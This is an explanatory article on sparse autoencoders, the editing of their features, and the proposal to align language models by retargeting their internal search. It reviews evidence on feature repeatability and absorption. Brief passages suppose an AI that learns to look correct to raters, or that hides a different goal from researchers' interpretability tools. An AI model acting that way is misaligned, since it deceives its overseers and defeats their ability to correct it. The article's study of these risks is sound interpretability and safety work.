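# Editing sparse autoencoder features as a route to AI alignment

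## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its features are edited

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary. Many features match something a person can name, such as a famous bridge, an apostrophe, or a bug in a piece of code. Researchers can also edit the model's activity by changing the amounts of features in the sum and letting the model continue from the altered total.

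SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this work into breaking a network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess. An SAE is one way to find the parts, and editing a feature is one way to test a guess about what it does. Another motive for editing features is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. If a feature represented deception, one could try to turn it down directly instead of training the model until its answers stop looking deceptive.

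### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the result to compute a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The model computes new activations for every text, while its weights stay fixed once training ends.

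Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a series of layers that share a running total, called the residual stream. The total starts as the token's original vector, and each layer takes its input from the total and adds its output back in. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Since the layers have no other channel between them, a change to the stream at one layer can reach every later layer, which makes the stream a convenient place to intervene.

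Each token has one such vector, and information moves only forward through the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's activations at the word "bar" are the same in both sentences, because the words that settle its meaning come later. The SAE features at a token therefore reflect only the text up to that token.

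### Why single neurons were hard to read

Some early interpretability work studied neurons, the individual units of a layer, in the hope that each would represent one thing. Some neurons do, such as those in image models that respond to curves at a particular angle, but most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, have the same problem. For the residual stream, there is no reason to expect the coordinates to be readable, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights on either side to match, which would change the numbers in every coordinate without changing the model's behavior.

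One explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with n.

The overlap causes errors when concepts are read, but the scheme works as long as concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. For example, three concepts can be represented in two dimensions as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first is present, with strength 1, reading along its own arrow gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes this error completely. If the first two are both present with strength 1,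 reading along each of their arrows gives 0.5 instead of 1, and replacing negative numbers with zero doesn't correct that.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn to store more concepts than they have dimensions. The networks were trained to store five made-up concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

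That demonstration used toy models, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that concepts stored at right angles also produce polysemantic neurons if their arrows don't line up with the neuron axes. Superposition in trained language models remains a disputed hypothesis, but it led people to build SAEs.

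### The autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, it should be possible to work backwards from a large pile of activations to the directions. An SAE is an attempt at this. Researchers run a language model over a great deal of text, record the activation vector x at one chosen place, and train a two-step network on the recordings while the language model itself stays untouched:

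z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a much longer vector z, with one entry per feature that measures how active the feature is. W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and offsets, and σ is a function that sets many of the entries to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, zeroes everything negative. Another, JumpReLU, zeroes everything below a threshold learned separately for each feature. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation from z. Row i of W_dec, written d_i, is the decoder direction of feature i, and the reconstruction is the weighted sum x̂ = b_dec + z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + ...

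Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used the sum of the activities as the penalty, known as L1. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the number of active features instead, known as L0.

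The choice of penalty matters for later edits because an SAE trained with L1 tends to underestimate how much of a feature is present. Suppose an activation contains a single direction of length 1 with true strength a. Under L1, the best activity z minimises (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2, always a little too low. Under L0, the best z is exactly a, or zero if a is too weak for the better reconstruction to outweigh the penalty.

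A network could lower its L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by making every z tiny and every decoder direction very long. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of the directions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the report on Anthropic's SAEs for its model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead multiplied each activity by the length of its direction before applying the penalty.

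Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream at the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. For 82% of the features sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so these features did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

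Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations with few active features. The loss doesn't measure whether people can understand those features, though researchers hope they will. Shi and colleagues note that a wide dictionary supplies candidate directions, and that an SAE will return a reconstruction whether or not the assumptions behind it hold.

### How features get their labels

A newly trained feature has only an index number, with no description of what it responds to. To find out, a researcher collects the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. Feature 31,164,353 in the largest of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, for example, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while weaker ones extend to similar bridges and other tourist sights.

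Nobody can interpret millions of features by hand, so language models do most of it. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure devised earlier at OpenAI. A language model reads text samples on which a feature fires and writes a short description of the feature. It then uses only that description to predict how active the feature will be on other samples. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

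Individual features often scored low. The first five features in one early-layer dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33 (parts of names, mostly surnames), −0.11 (actions performed by a subject or object), 0.55 (the letter W), 0.57 (the number 5) and 0.19 (legal terms). On average, SAE features scored higher than the model's raw coordinates, random directions or the output of older statistical methods, but the lead had almost disappeared by the final layer.

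Jørgensen and Hansen propose a third way, which starts from labelled data. They take forum posts that users have tagged with a topic, such as "baseball", and look for features that fire often on posts with the tag and rarely on posts without it.

All of these methods label a feature using the inputs that activate it. It is much harder to check whether the feature activates *whenever* the concept is present, and Templeton and colleagues say they had difficulty measuring this. They also warn that a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no effect on what the model does. Testing for an effect requires intervening on the feature.

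### Clamping, ablation and addition

The standard edit is clamping, which holds a feature's activity at a chosen value α whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues did it as follows, at every token:

1. Run the model up to the layer where the SAE sits, and take the activation x.
2. Compute the feature activities z and the reconstruction x̂.
3. Keep the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
4. In z, replace the activity z_f of the chosen feature f with α, and leave the others alone.
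5. Decode the altered z.
6. Add e back, and let the rest of the model run on the result.

The third and sixth steps matter because x̂ is a lossy copy of x. If the model continued from x̂ alone, it would lose everything the SAE fails to reconstruct, and its behaviour would change even without an edit. With e added back, setting α equal to z_f returns exactly x.

The whole procedure collapses into one line. Only one term of the decoder's sum changes, from z_fd_f to αd_f, so the altered reconstruction is x̂ + (α − z_f)d_f. Adding the error gives

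x̂ + (α − z_f)d_f + (x − x̂) = x + (α − z_f)d_f

The reconstruction cancels, leaving the original activation plus a multiple of a single direction. Clamping is therefore a special case of a steering vector, the general name for any direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. Unusually, the size of the added vector depends on the input, through z_f.

For example, an activation might be x = (2, 1, 0), and a feature might have activity z_f = 2 and direction d_f = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. Clamping the feature to 5 adds (5 − 2) × d_f = (1.8, 2.4, 0), so the model continues from (3.8, 3.4, 0). Ablation clamps the feature to zero, which subtracts 2 × d_f = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0). The result has no component along d_f, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

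The removal is this clean only because of the numbers chosen. The encoder has its own weights and thresholds, so z_f may not equal the amount of d_f in x. If z_f is too low, as L1 training tends to make it, ablation leaves some of d_f behind. Any part of the concept that the SAE failed to capture also remains, in the error term e, which the edit doesn't change.

The third kind of edit, addition, skips the reading altogether and adds a fixed multiple of d_f at every token. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, used this form for their main tests of SAEs. The three edits differ in what they do to tokens on which the feature was more or less active beforehand:

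| Activity before the edit | Clamp to 5 | Ablate | Add 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 d_f | no change | +3 d_f |
| 2 | +3 d_f | −2 d_f | +3 d_f |
| 5 | no change | −5 d_f | +3 d_f |
| 7 | −2 d_f | −7 d_f | +3 d_f |

Ablating a feature changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive, which in a sparse dictionary is nearly all of them. Clamping a feature to a high value is far less selective. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting effects usually required values outside the range the feature reaches by itself, and they typically tried values up to ten times its maximum in either direction. Clamping to ten times the maximum adds between nine and ten times the maximum on every token, so in practice it is the same as adding a fixed amount. They suspected that such large values are needed because related features normally activate together, while the edit changes only one. At around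 a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

An edit can also affect other features. If a second feature has direction d_g, also of length 1, the amount of x along d_g changes by (α − z_f) times the overlap between d_f and d_g. In the worked example, a feature pointing along the first axis has an overlap of 0.6 with f, so clamping f to 5 changes the amount of x along that axis by 1.8. The amount along the third axis does not change. If the superposition hypothesis is right, such overlaps are everywhere, though most are small. They are one source of side effects, which are changes in behaviour or ability that an edit was not supposed to cause.

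An edit can change several features at once, since the pushes add up. Cunningham and colleagues did this with sentences like "Alice gave a snack to", where the model has to predict who receives something. They ran the model on a variant with a different name, saved the feature activities, and wrote some of the saved values into the run on the original sentence. Changing a fairly small number of SAE features brought the model's prediction closer to its prediction for the variant than changing the same number of components from principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation. In a simpler test, they ablated a feature that fires on apostrophes. The prediction that fell most was the letter "s", as expected if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's".

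### Other ways to find a direction or change a model

Probes can detect concepts and steering vectors can change behaviour, both with fewer resources than an SAE. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from examples that people or another model have labelled as containing the concept or not. A linear probe learns one direction w and classifies an activation by how far it points along w. The simplest steering vector is the difference in means, which is the average activation over examples with the concept minus the average over examples without it. Unlike an SAE, both methods need someone to name the concept in advance and supply examples. Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet.

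A feature's success at detecting a property of the input is weak evidence that the model uses that feature. Shi and colleagues observe that a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from a randomly initialised network. They also cite earlier work on neurons that detect French text, in which ablating one such neuron raised the loss (the error in predicting the next token) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

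Developers mostly shape models with methods that don't require examining their internal workings. Prompting puts an instruction before the user's text. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on example answers, adjusting the weights to make those answers more likely. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does the same with far fewer resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which contains about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 correction has 65,536. Preference training uses judgments of answers instead of example answers. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the second model scores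 highly.

In fine-tuning and preference training, the signal comes from the text alone, so two internal computations that yield the same answer earn the same reward, and no one chooses which concepts the weight changes will affect. With a feature edit, the researcher picks the concept, can state the change to the activations exactly, and can undo it by switching it off. Whether this is useful in practice depends on three things that experiments can check. The first is whether the SAE has found the concept, so that the feature is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise. The second is whether the edit changes the model's behaviour as the label predicts, without breaking something else. The third is whether the edit achieves more than training on outputs would have, given the same data and effort. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the next, because a model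 may make no use of a feature that tracks its concept perfectly, and an edit that works as intended may still do worse than a few hours of fine-tuning.

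## The proposal: find the model's concepts, then change what it aims at

The plan to align a model by editing its concepts predates the SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues by about a year. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth (2022) complained that many alignment proposals consist of an elaborate scheme plus a remark that it would work much better with good interpretability tools. He argued that with tools that good, researchers could skip the scheme, find the part of the model that pursues goals, and give it a different goal. He called this "Just Retarget the Search".

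### A search with a replaceable goal

A search, in this sense, is a process that takes a goal and looks for a plan that achieves it. Write p for a plan, W(p) for the outcome that the system predicts from it, and U for a score on outcomes. The search returns

p* = argmax_p U(W(p))

which is the plan whose predicted outcome scores highest. The search is retargetable if U is an input that one can swap while the rest of the machinery stays the same. Route planners work like this, since the same program finds the way to Seattle or to Sacramento. In a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth pointed out that such a process can also call itself. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. This makes a retargetable search useful for hard problems, which is one reason to think that training might produce one.

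The proposal assumes that training does produce one. It also assumes that the model ends up with an internal concept of whatever people want it to aim at, such as human values, the user's intention, or corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction). Researchers would then take three steps:

1. Find the concept among the model's internal representations.
2. Find the search process.
3. Put the concept where the search takes its goal, by rewiring the model or by setting the activations that hold the goal.

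Setting U directly avoids a weakness of reward training. If raters catch every mistake in the training set, an assistant that aims to be correct earns the same rewards as one that aims only to look correct to them. The two behave differently only later, on questions that the raters can't check. Alignment researchers call this the inner alignment problem, where the system learns a goal that fits the rewards but isn't the one its developers intended. Setting U directly also spares developers from writing a reward function for something as vague as human values, because the model has already learned the concept from its data.

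Someone still has to choose the right target, which is the outer alignment problem, and Wentworth said his method doesn't solve it. He thought the target was probably not a single concept, so researchers would have to compose it from the concepts the model has. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values". Researchers would also have to repeat the retargeting during training, while the search was only partly formed, because otherwise the system might be misaligned before the first edit. He did not think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

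### Would a trained model contain such a search?

Critics in the comments under the post doubted this assumption in particular. Efficient searches rely on heuristics, which are shortcuts for judging which options are worth exploring, and a heuristic can be specific to one goal. The route-finding algorithm A* is a simple case. It explores points in order of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of reaching point n and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost to the destination. If h is the straight-line distance between n and the destination, a new destination updates h automatically. If h is a stored table of driving times to Seattle, a search for Sacramento will waste its effort heading for Seattle. One commenter's example was the chess program Stockfish. Its search could in principle aim to have as many pawns as possible, but its shortcuts for judging positions and its tables of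 solved endgames are all about winning.

Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal, and that general methods exist for producing them. For instance, ignoring the walls of a maze gives straight-line distance as a heuristic, and this works for any two points. He added that because the search calls itself on subproblems, researchers should retarget only the outermost call and let the system keep setting its own subgoals. His main critic accepted that a model could be built this way, but still expected real systems to be tuned to the tasks they trained on, with search playing a minor role. Another commenter worried that a retargeted system might pursue its new goal much less competently than its old one and lose out to unedited systems.

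*Searching for Search* (2022) raises the more basic difficulty that researchers have little idea what kinds of algorithm neural networks learn, or even what should count as "search". SAEs don't help much with this, because a dictionary of features lists things that the activations at one place in the model may represent, whereas a search is a process that could extend over many layers and tokens.

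### Ontology identification

SAEs are more relevant to finding the target concept. An ontology is the set of concepts a person or system uses to represent the world, and ontology identification means finding which parts of a model's internals correspond to which things in the world. The best-known account of the problem is in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit.

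ARC imagined a vault with a diamond in it. A neural network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the owners choose actions whose forecast footage looks good. Suppose one sequence lets a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. The footage looks fine, but to forecast it correctly, the predictor may have had to represent the theft, and the owners want access to that information.

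The owners could train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" But they can only train it on cases where they know the answer. A reporter would score perfectly on those cases whether it translated the predictor's own representation of the diamond or worked out what a person watching the footage would say. The two methods give different answers only when the footage misleads people, and then the owners' labels would be wrong too.

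Translation might be hard even without this ambiguity. People think of the diamond as an object with a location, but the predictor might track atoms or use concepts that nobody has a name for. Then no single variable inside it would mean "the diamond is in the vault", and someone would have to work out which combinations of variables do.

SAE features have part of this problem too, because their labels come from the text that activates them. A feature that fires on lies in the samples might track falsehood or statements a reader would recognise as false. Retargeting a model at what readers recognise as honest would again produce an assistant that aims to look correct.

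### Natural abstractions

The case for expecting usable concepts inside a model rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so that many different learners, including people and neural networks, end up with roughly the same ones. A gas in a box illustrates the idea. Collisions soon scramble the details of individual molecules, and almost nothing about the gas helps to predict its later behaviour except a few totals, such as its energy and volume. More generally, if x is the detailed state of something and y is something far away from it, a natural abstraction is a short summary s(x) for which

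P(y | x) ≈ P(y | s(x))

Any system that has to predict y benefits from learning s, whatever its design. If the hypothesis is right, a network trained on human text should have concepts of trees and bridges that are close to the human ones. Values are a harder case, because people disagree about what is good and it isn't obvious that one short summary captures what they all mean by "good". A particular user's intention is narrower, and a model has to infer something like it all the time to predict how a conversation will continue.

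### How SAEs entered the plan

Wentworth's post described no tool for finding concepts, but in 2023 SAEs began to look like one. Researchers were already adding steering vectors to models, a practice called activation engineering. They largely had to guess which additions would work, because nobody had a list of the concepts a model used or the layers where it used them.

A LessWrong post that year proposed combining the two techniques. An SAE's encoder maps activations to concepts, and activation engineering maps concepts back to activations. A researcher with both could read and edit a layer's concepts.

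The writer had repeated the SAE experiments on Pythia 70M, a small open model, expanding its 512 dimensions to 5,120 features. Only about one feature in twenty fired on the small sample of text. The writer then trained SAEs on Meta's Llama-2 7B, which is a hundred times larger. Many features had an apparent theme, although Pythia's later layers looked more garbled than its early ones. One feature responded most to "vs", "differently" and "compared". A reader warned that such lists can mislead, because that feature might detect those particular words, or comparisons in general, or it might belong to some mechanism for completing discussions of shopping lists.

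Building on these results, the post proposed a plan for alignment, which the writer labelled "wild speculation". Researchers would train an SAE on every layer, ablate features in one layer and record which features changed in the next, producing a graph of how concepts influence one another. With that graph, they could understand the model well enough to retarget its search, and then use it to help align more powerful models.

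An early test of the more modest claim, that features work well for steering, had mixed results. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind broke existing steering vectors for GPT-2 XL into SAE features. For anger, a single feature steered better than the original vector, with no trade-off between the measures they used. For weddings, the SAE's reconstruction of the vector steered slightly worse than the vector itself.

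### The argument over whether it matters that edits work

In *tailcalled's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer tailcalled proposed that language models can't do very much. If so, a record of which prompts lead to which outputs would be all the interpretation anyone could get for almost all purposes. In an exchange on 16 August 2024, another user asked whether SAEs weren't useful for finding and changing specific representations. tailcalled thought not, because there are often more direct ways to intervene, such as gradient updates, the weight changes made in fine-tuning.

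The other user conceded that feature edits did not produce more impressive outputs than basic fine-tuning, but argued that "the fact that they work at all" was what mattered, because it gave some reason to believe that the methods would scale and eventually serve ontology identification and Wentworth's plan. The user compared this to teaching a dog to sit. Rewards work pretty well, but someone who understood the dog's brain in detail and could modify the circuits that represent "sitting" could do it more quickly, efficiently and robustly.

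The analogy understates how well fine-tuning competes with circuit editing on speed. Training a dog with treats takes months, while fine-tuning a model can take a few hours and requires no theory of its circuits. The analogy works better for robustness. A dog trained with treats might have learned to sit only when it can smell one, and its training record wouldn't reveal this. Changing the right circuit could make the dog sit whether or not it smells a treat. But the analogy assumes that the trainer has found the right circuit, and a successful edit is only modest evidence of that. It shows that pushing the model's activations along some direction changes the output, which is also true of steering vectors found without an SAE.

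tailcalled replied that retargeting a search is only interesting if the search can "do big stuff in the world", and that language models couldn't. In this view they were too busy copying information around. They might produce text that looked like software, for example, but nothing in their training aimed at a large program that would run without crashing and accomplish something.

This part of the reply is now out of date. In 2026 language models work as agents. A surrounding program lets the model run commands, feeds the results back to it as text, and repeats. Such agents often finish software tasks, including the debugging, that would take a skilled person a day or more. Elsewhere on the same page, tailcalled had predicted that people would use AI as little more than "a more flexible interface to text", though they later wrote that things could go many other ways. If models contain a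 retargetable search, it is now capable enough to make retargeting worthwhile.

However, the success of agents doesn't show that they contain one. An agent can write a plan, carry out a step and read the plan again, so some of what looks like search may take place in the text instead of the activations. tailcalled argues in a later post, *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability*, that even generating ordinary text requires feeding each token back into the network, and that interpretability research rarely models that loop. A feature edit can still influence the whole loop if researchers apply it at every token, but the agent's goal may not be stored in any one place in the network.

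Users can also redirect an agent by typing a new instruction. This changes the task, whereas Wentworth's proposal concerns what makes the model follow instructions and what it would do if an instruction conflicted with its other aims. The remark about gradient updates did not depend on models being weak. Testing it requires comparing feature edits directly with fine-tuning.

In the later post, tailcalled also argues that SAE features correspond to features of words and text, not necessarily of reality. A model could represent talk about kings without representing what a king does to his kingdom. One commenter answered that many inferences depend on the same fact about a situation, so training should push the model to use one internal feature for all of them instead of keeping many incomplete copies. That is a reason to look for concepts in activations, although the evidence that SAE features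 match those concepts is mixed.

### What has to be true of the target

Apart from the existence of a search, the proposal needs four things to be true of the concept that researchers want the model to aim at:

1. The concept exists in the model.
2. Researchers can locate it and distinguish it from similar concepts.
3. The model acts on it.
4. It stays in place, with the same meaning, under further training.

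Failing to find an SAE feature for "what the user intends" is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the SAE may have missed it. Bushnaq warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that an SAE could capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still add just a fraction of a unit to the model's prediction loss, so a small increase in loss is little assurance that the SAE has found most of the features. In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are especially good for discovering concepts nobody had thought of, and may be less effective for acting on known ones. Retargeting starts from a concept that people have already named, so it is a use for which SAEs may be less effective.

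Editing features can help locate a concept if someone thinks of a case where two similar concepts have different consequences. In ARC's vault example, "the diamond is present" and "the camera shows a diamond" are usually true together. Suppose the predictor can also forecast what the owner will find on opening the vault. Turning down a feature for the diamond's presence should change that forecast, while turning down a feature for the camera image should change the predicted footage but not what the owner is predicted to find.

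Edits are best at testing whether the model acts on a concept. If ablating a feature changes a decision in the predicted way, the feature had some influence on the decision. Clamping a feature far above its normal range gives weaker evidence, because it can have effects that the feature never has in ordinary use.

Checking for stability requires repeating the test after more training. Steering vectors provide some encouraging evidence. In the discussion of their post, Conmy and Nanda mention earlier work in which vectors found in the base version of Llama-2 also worked in the chat version, which had been trained further. This is still far from showing that a goal would survive. Commenters under Wentworth's post raised a harder case, in which a system already has a different goal and hides it from the researchers' tools. One suggestion, which would be expensive, was to run the tools continuously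 from the start of training to see a goal before the system can conceal it.

Less ambitious uses of features need fewer of these conditions. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* (2023) suggests using internal concepts as warning signs. Nobody needs to worry if the concept of supervillainy becomes active while the model is writing a superhero comic, but if it does so while the model is helping to plan a disarmament conference, the operators discard the text and try again. The detector must rarely miss the concept, but some false alarms are acceptable, and nobody has to change what the model aims at.

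Retargeting requires changing the model's goal, which is much harder than changing its topic. In the formula for search, a feature might be part of U, the score that ranks outcomes, or it might just as well be part of the model's picture of its situation or of its predictions W. Suppose a travel assistant looks for the cheapest trip. Turning up a feature for Paris could make it write about Paris, or even book a flight there because it now treats the user as having asked for one, while it still chooses the cheapest fare. To find out whether the edit had made reaching Paris its goal, researchers would have to introduce an obstacle or a competing option. They could cancel the flights and see whether the assistant looks for a train, or offer it a much cheaper holiday in Rome and see whether it still chooses Paris. They could also check whether it takes steps that help the traveller get to Paris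 but are unrelated to the city itself, such as renewing a passport.

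## Whether features are the model's own concepts

To retarget a model, researchers would need to know its ontology, and an SAE's dictionary might be a list of the concepts in it. If so, a second SAE trained on the same activations should produce much the same dictionary. Each feature should be active whenever its concept is present, and the features together should account for most of what the model does. An SAE fitted to an untrained network should look clearly worse. Researchers have tested all four predictions, mostly on small open models.

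### Repeatability

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested how much the seed matters. They trained SAEs on the output of a feedforward (MLP) layer, the part of a transformer that contains its neurons, in the small model Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

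Features come in no particular order, so the researchers first paired them up. They used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular.

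By this test, two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. In the larger model Llama 3.1 8B, two SAEs, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted with 86.5% accuracy where it would fire. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no concept of these abbreviated country names.

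How often separate training runs find the same features depends on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero, agreed least often. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more often, and earlier work on smaller SAEs of this type for GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap. Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training.

An SAE can reconstruct well without learning repeatable features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, all for Google's Gemma 2 2B. A TopK-family SAE trained on 5 million tokens came fairly close to the reference in reconstruction, but only 2% of its features passed Paulo and Belrose's test for a match. With 50 million tokens, 29% passed. *SAE Training Dataset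 Influence in Feature Matching* found that changing the training text altered the features even more than changing the seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which features fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, picked one, and counted how many of the other 95 had a similar decoder direction for each of its features. This test is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

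Deleting stable features hurt GPT-2's predictions far more than deleting unstable ones. This was true even though the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable features firing less than half as often. Unstable features also tended to track surface patterns in the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

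The unstable features filled roughly the same region of activation space from run to run, but with different axes, so they weren't just noise. A plane has no preferred axes, so two SAEs can describe the same plane with different directions and reconstruct it equally well. Removing a feature can therefore be a different edit depending on the SAE's seed. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest using stability across seeds as a filter. This seems sensible, although it requires several training runs, and a stable feature can still have the wrong label.

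### Splitting and absorption

Larger SAEs often replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fires on tokens that begin with lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with capital "L". This kind of splitting is mostly harmless, since anyone who wants to edit "starts with L" can edit both features.

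A related problem, feature absorption, is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, feature 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short", even though Gemma can spell the word. Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", carries the information about the first letter instead.

Chanin and colleagues worked this out with a linear probe for words that start with S. Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of "starts with S" as feature 6510 does on other words. Ablating feature 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, ablating what was left had no significant effect.

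The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose the activation on "short" is s + h, where s is the "starts with S" direction, h is the "short" direction, and the two are perpendicular with length 1. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features, each with activity 1, to reconstruct this activation, so the L0 and L1 penalties are both 2. If the "short" feature instead points along (s + h)/√2 and has activity √2, the reconstruction is still exact, but L0 falls to 1 and L1 to about 1.41. This reduction requires the "starts with S" feature to stay off for this word.

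The same saving is possible whenever one concept implies another. In a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, an SAE recovered four independent concepts perfectly, but absorption appeared once they made one concept occur only with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wide and very sparse SAEs.

Absorption makes edits miss some cases and affect others unintentionally. Ablating feature 6510 would not stop the model from treating "short" as a word that starts with S, while ablating feature 1085 to suppress the word "short" would also remove information about its spelling. Features for concepts that matter for safety could have the same gaps. If an SAE had one feature for deception and a narrower one for financial fraud, the broad feature might not activate on fraud, and ablating it would not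 suppress that kind of deception.

Choosing a different dictionary size may not help if there is no right size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that SAEs produce "a unique and complete list of atomic features". In one case that Chanin and colleagues cite, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions split a feature for Einstein into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". An earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, compared dictionaries ranging from 768 to nearly 100,000 features. The larger dictionaries contained both features closely resembling those in the smaller ones and entirely new features.

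Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that there is a right answer. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of "atomic" features, where atom i is present in a share p_i of the texts. Under some further conditions, they prove that an SAE with room for only m features will still recover atom i if

p_i ≥ C · T(m)

Here T(m) is the sum of the shares of all atoms except the m most common, and C is a constant. A small SAE should therefore find the most common atoms, and larger SAEs should keep those and add rarer ones.

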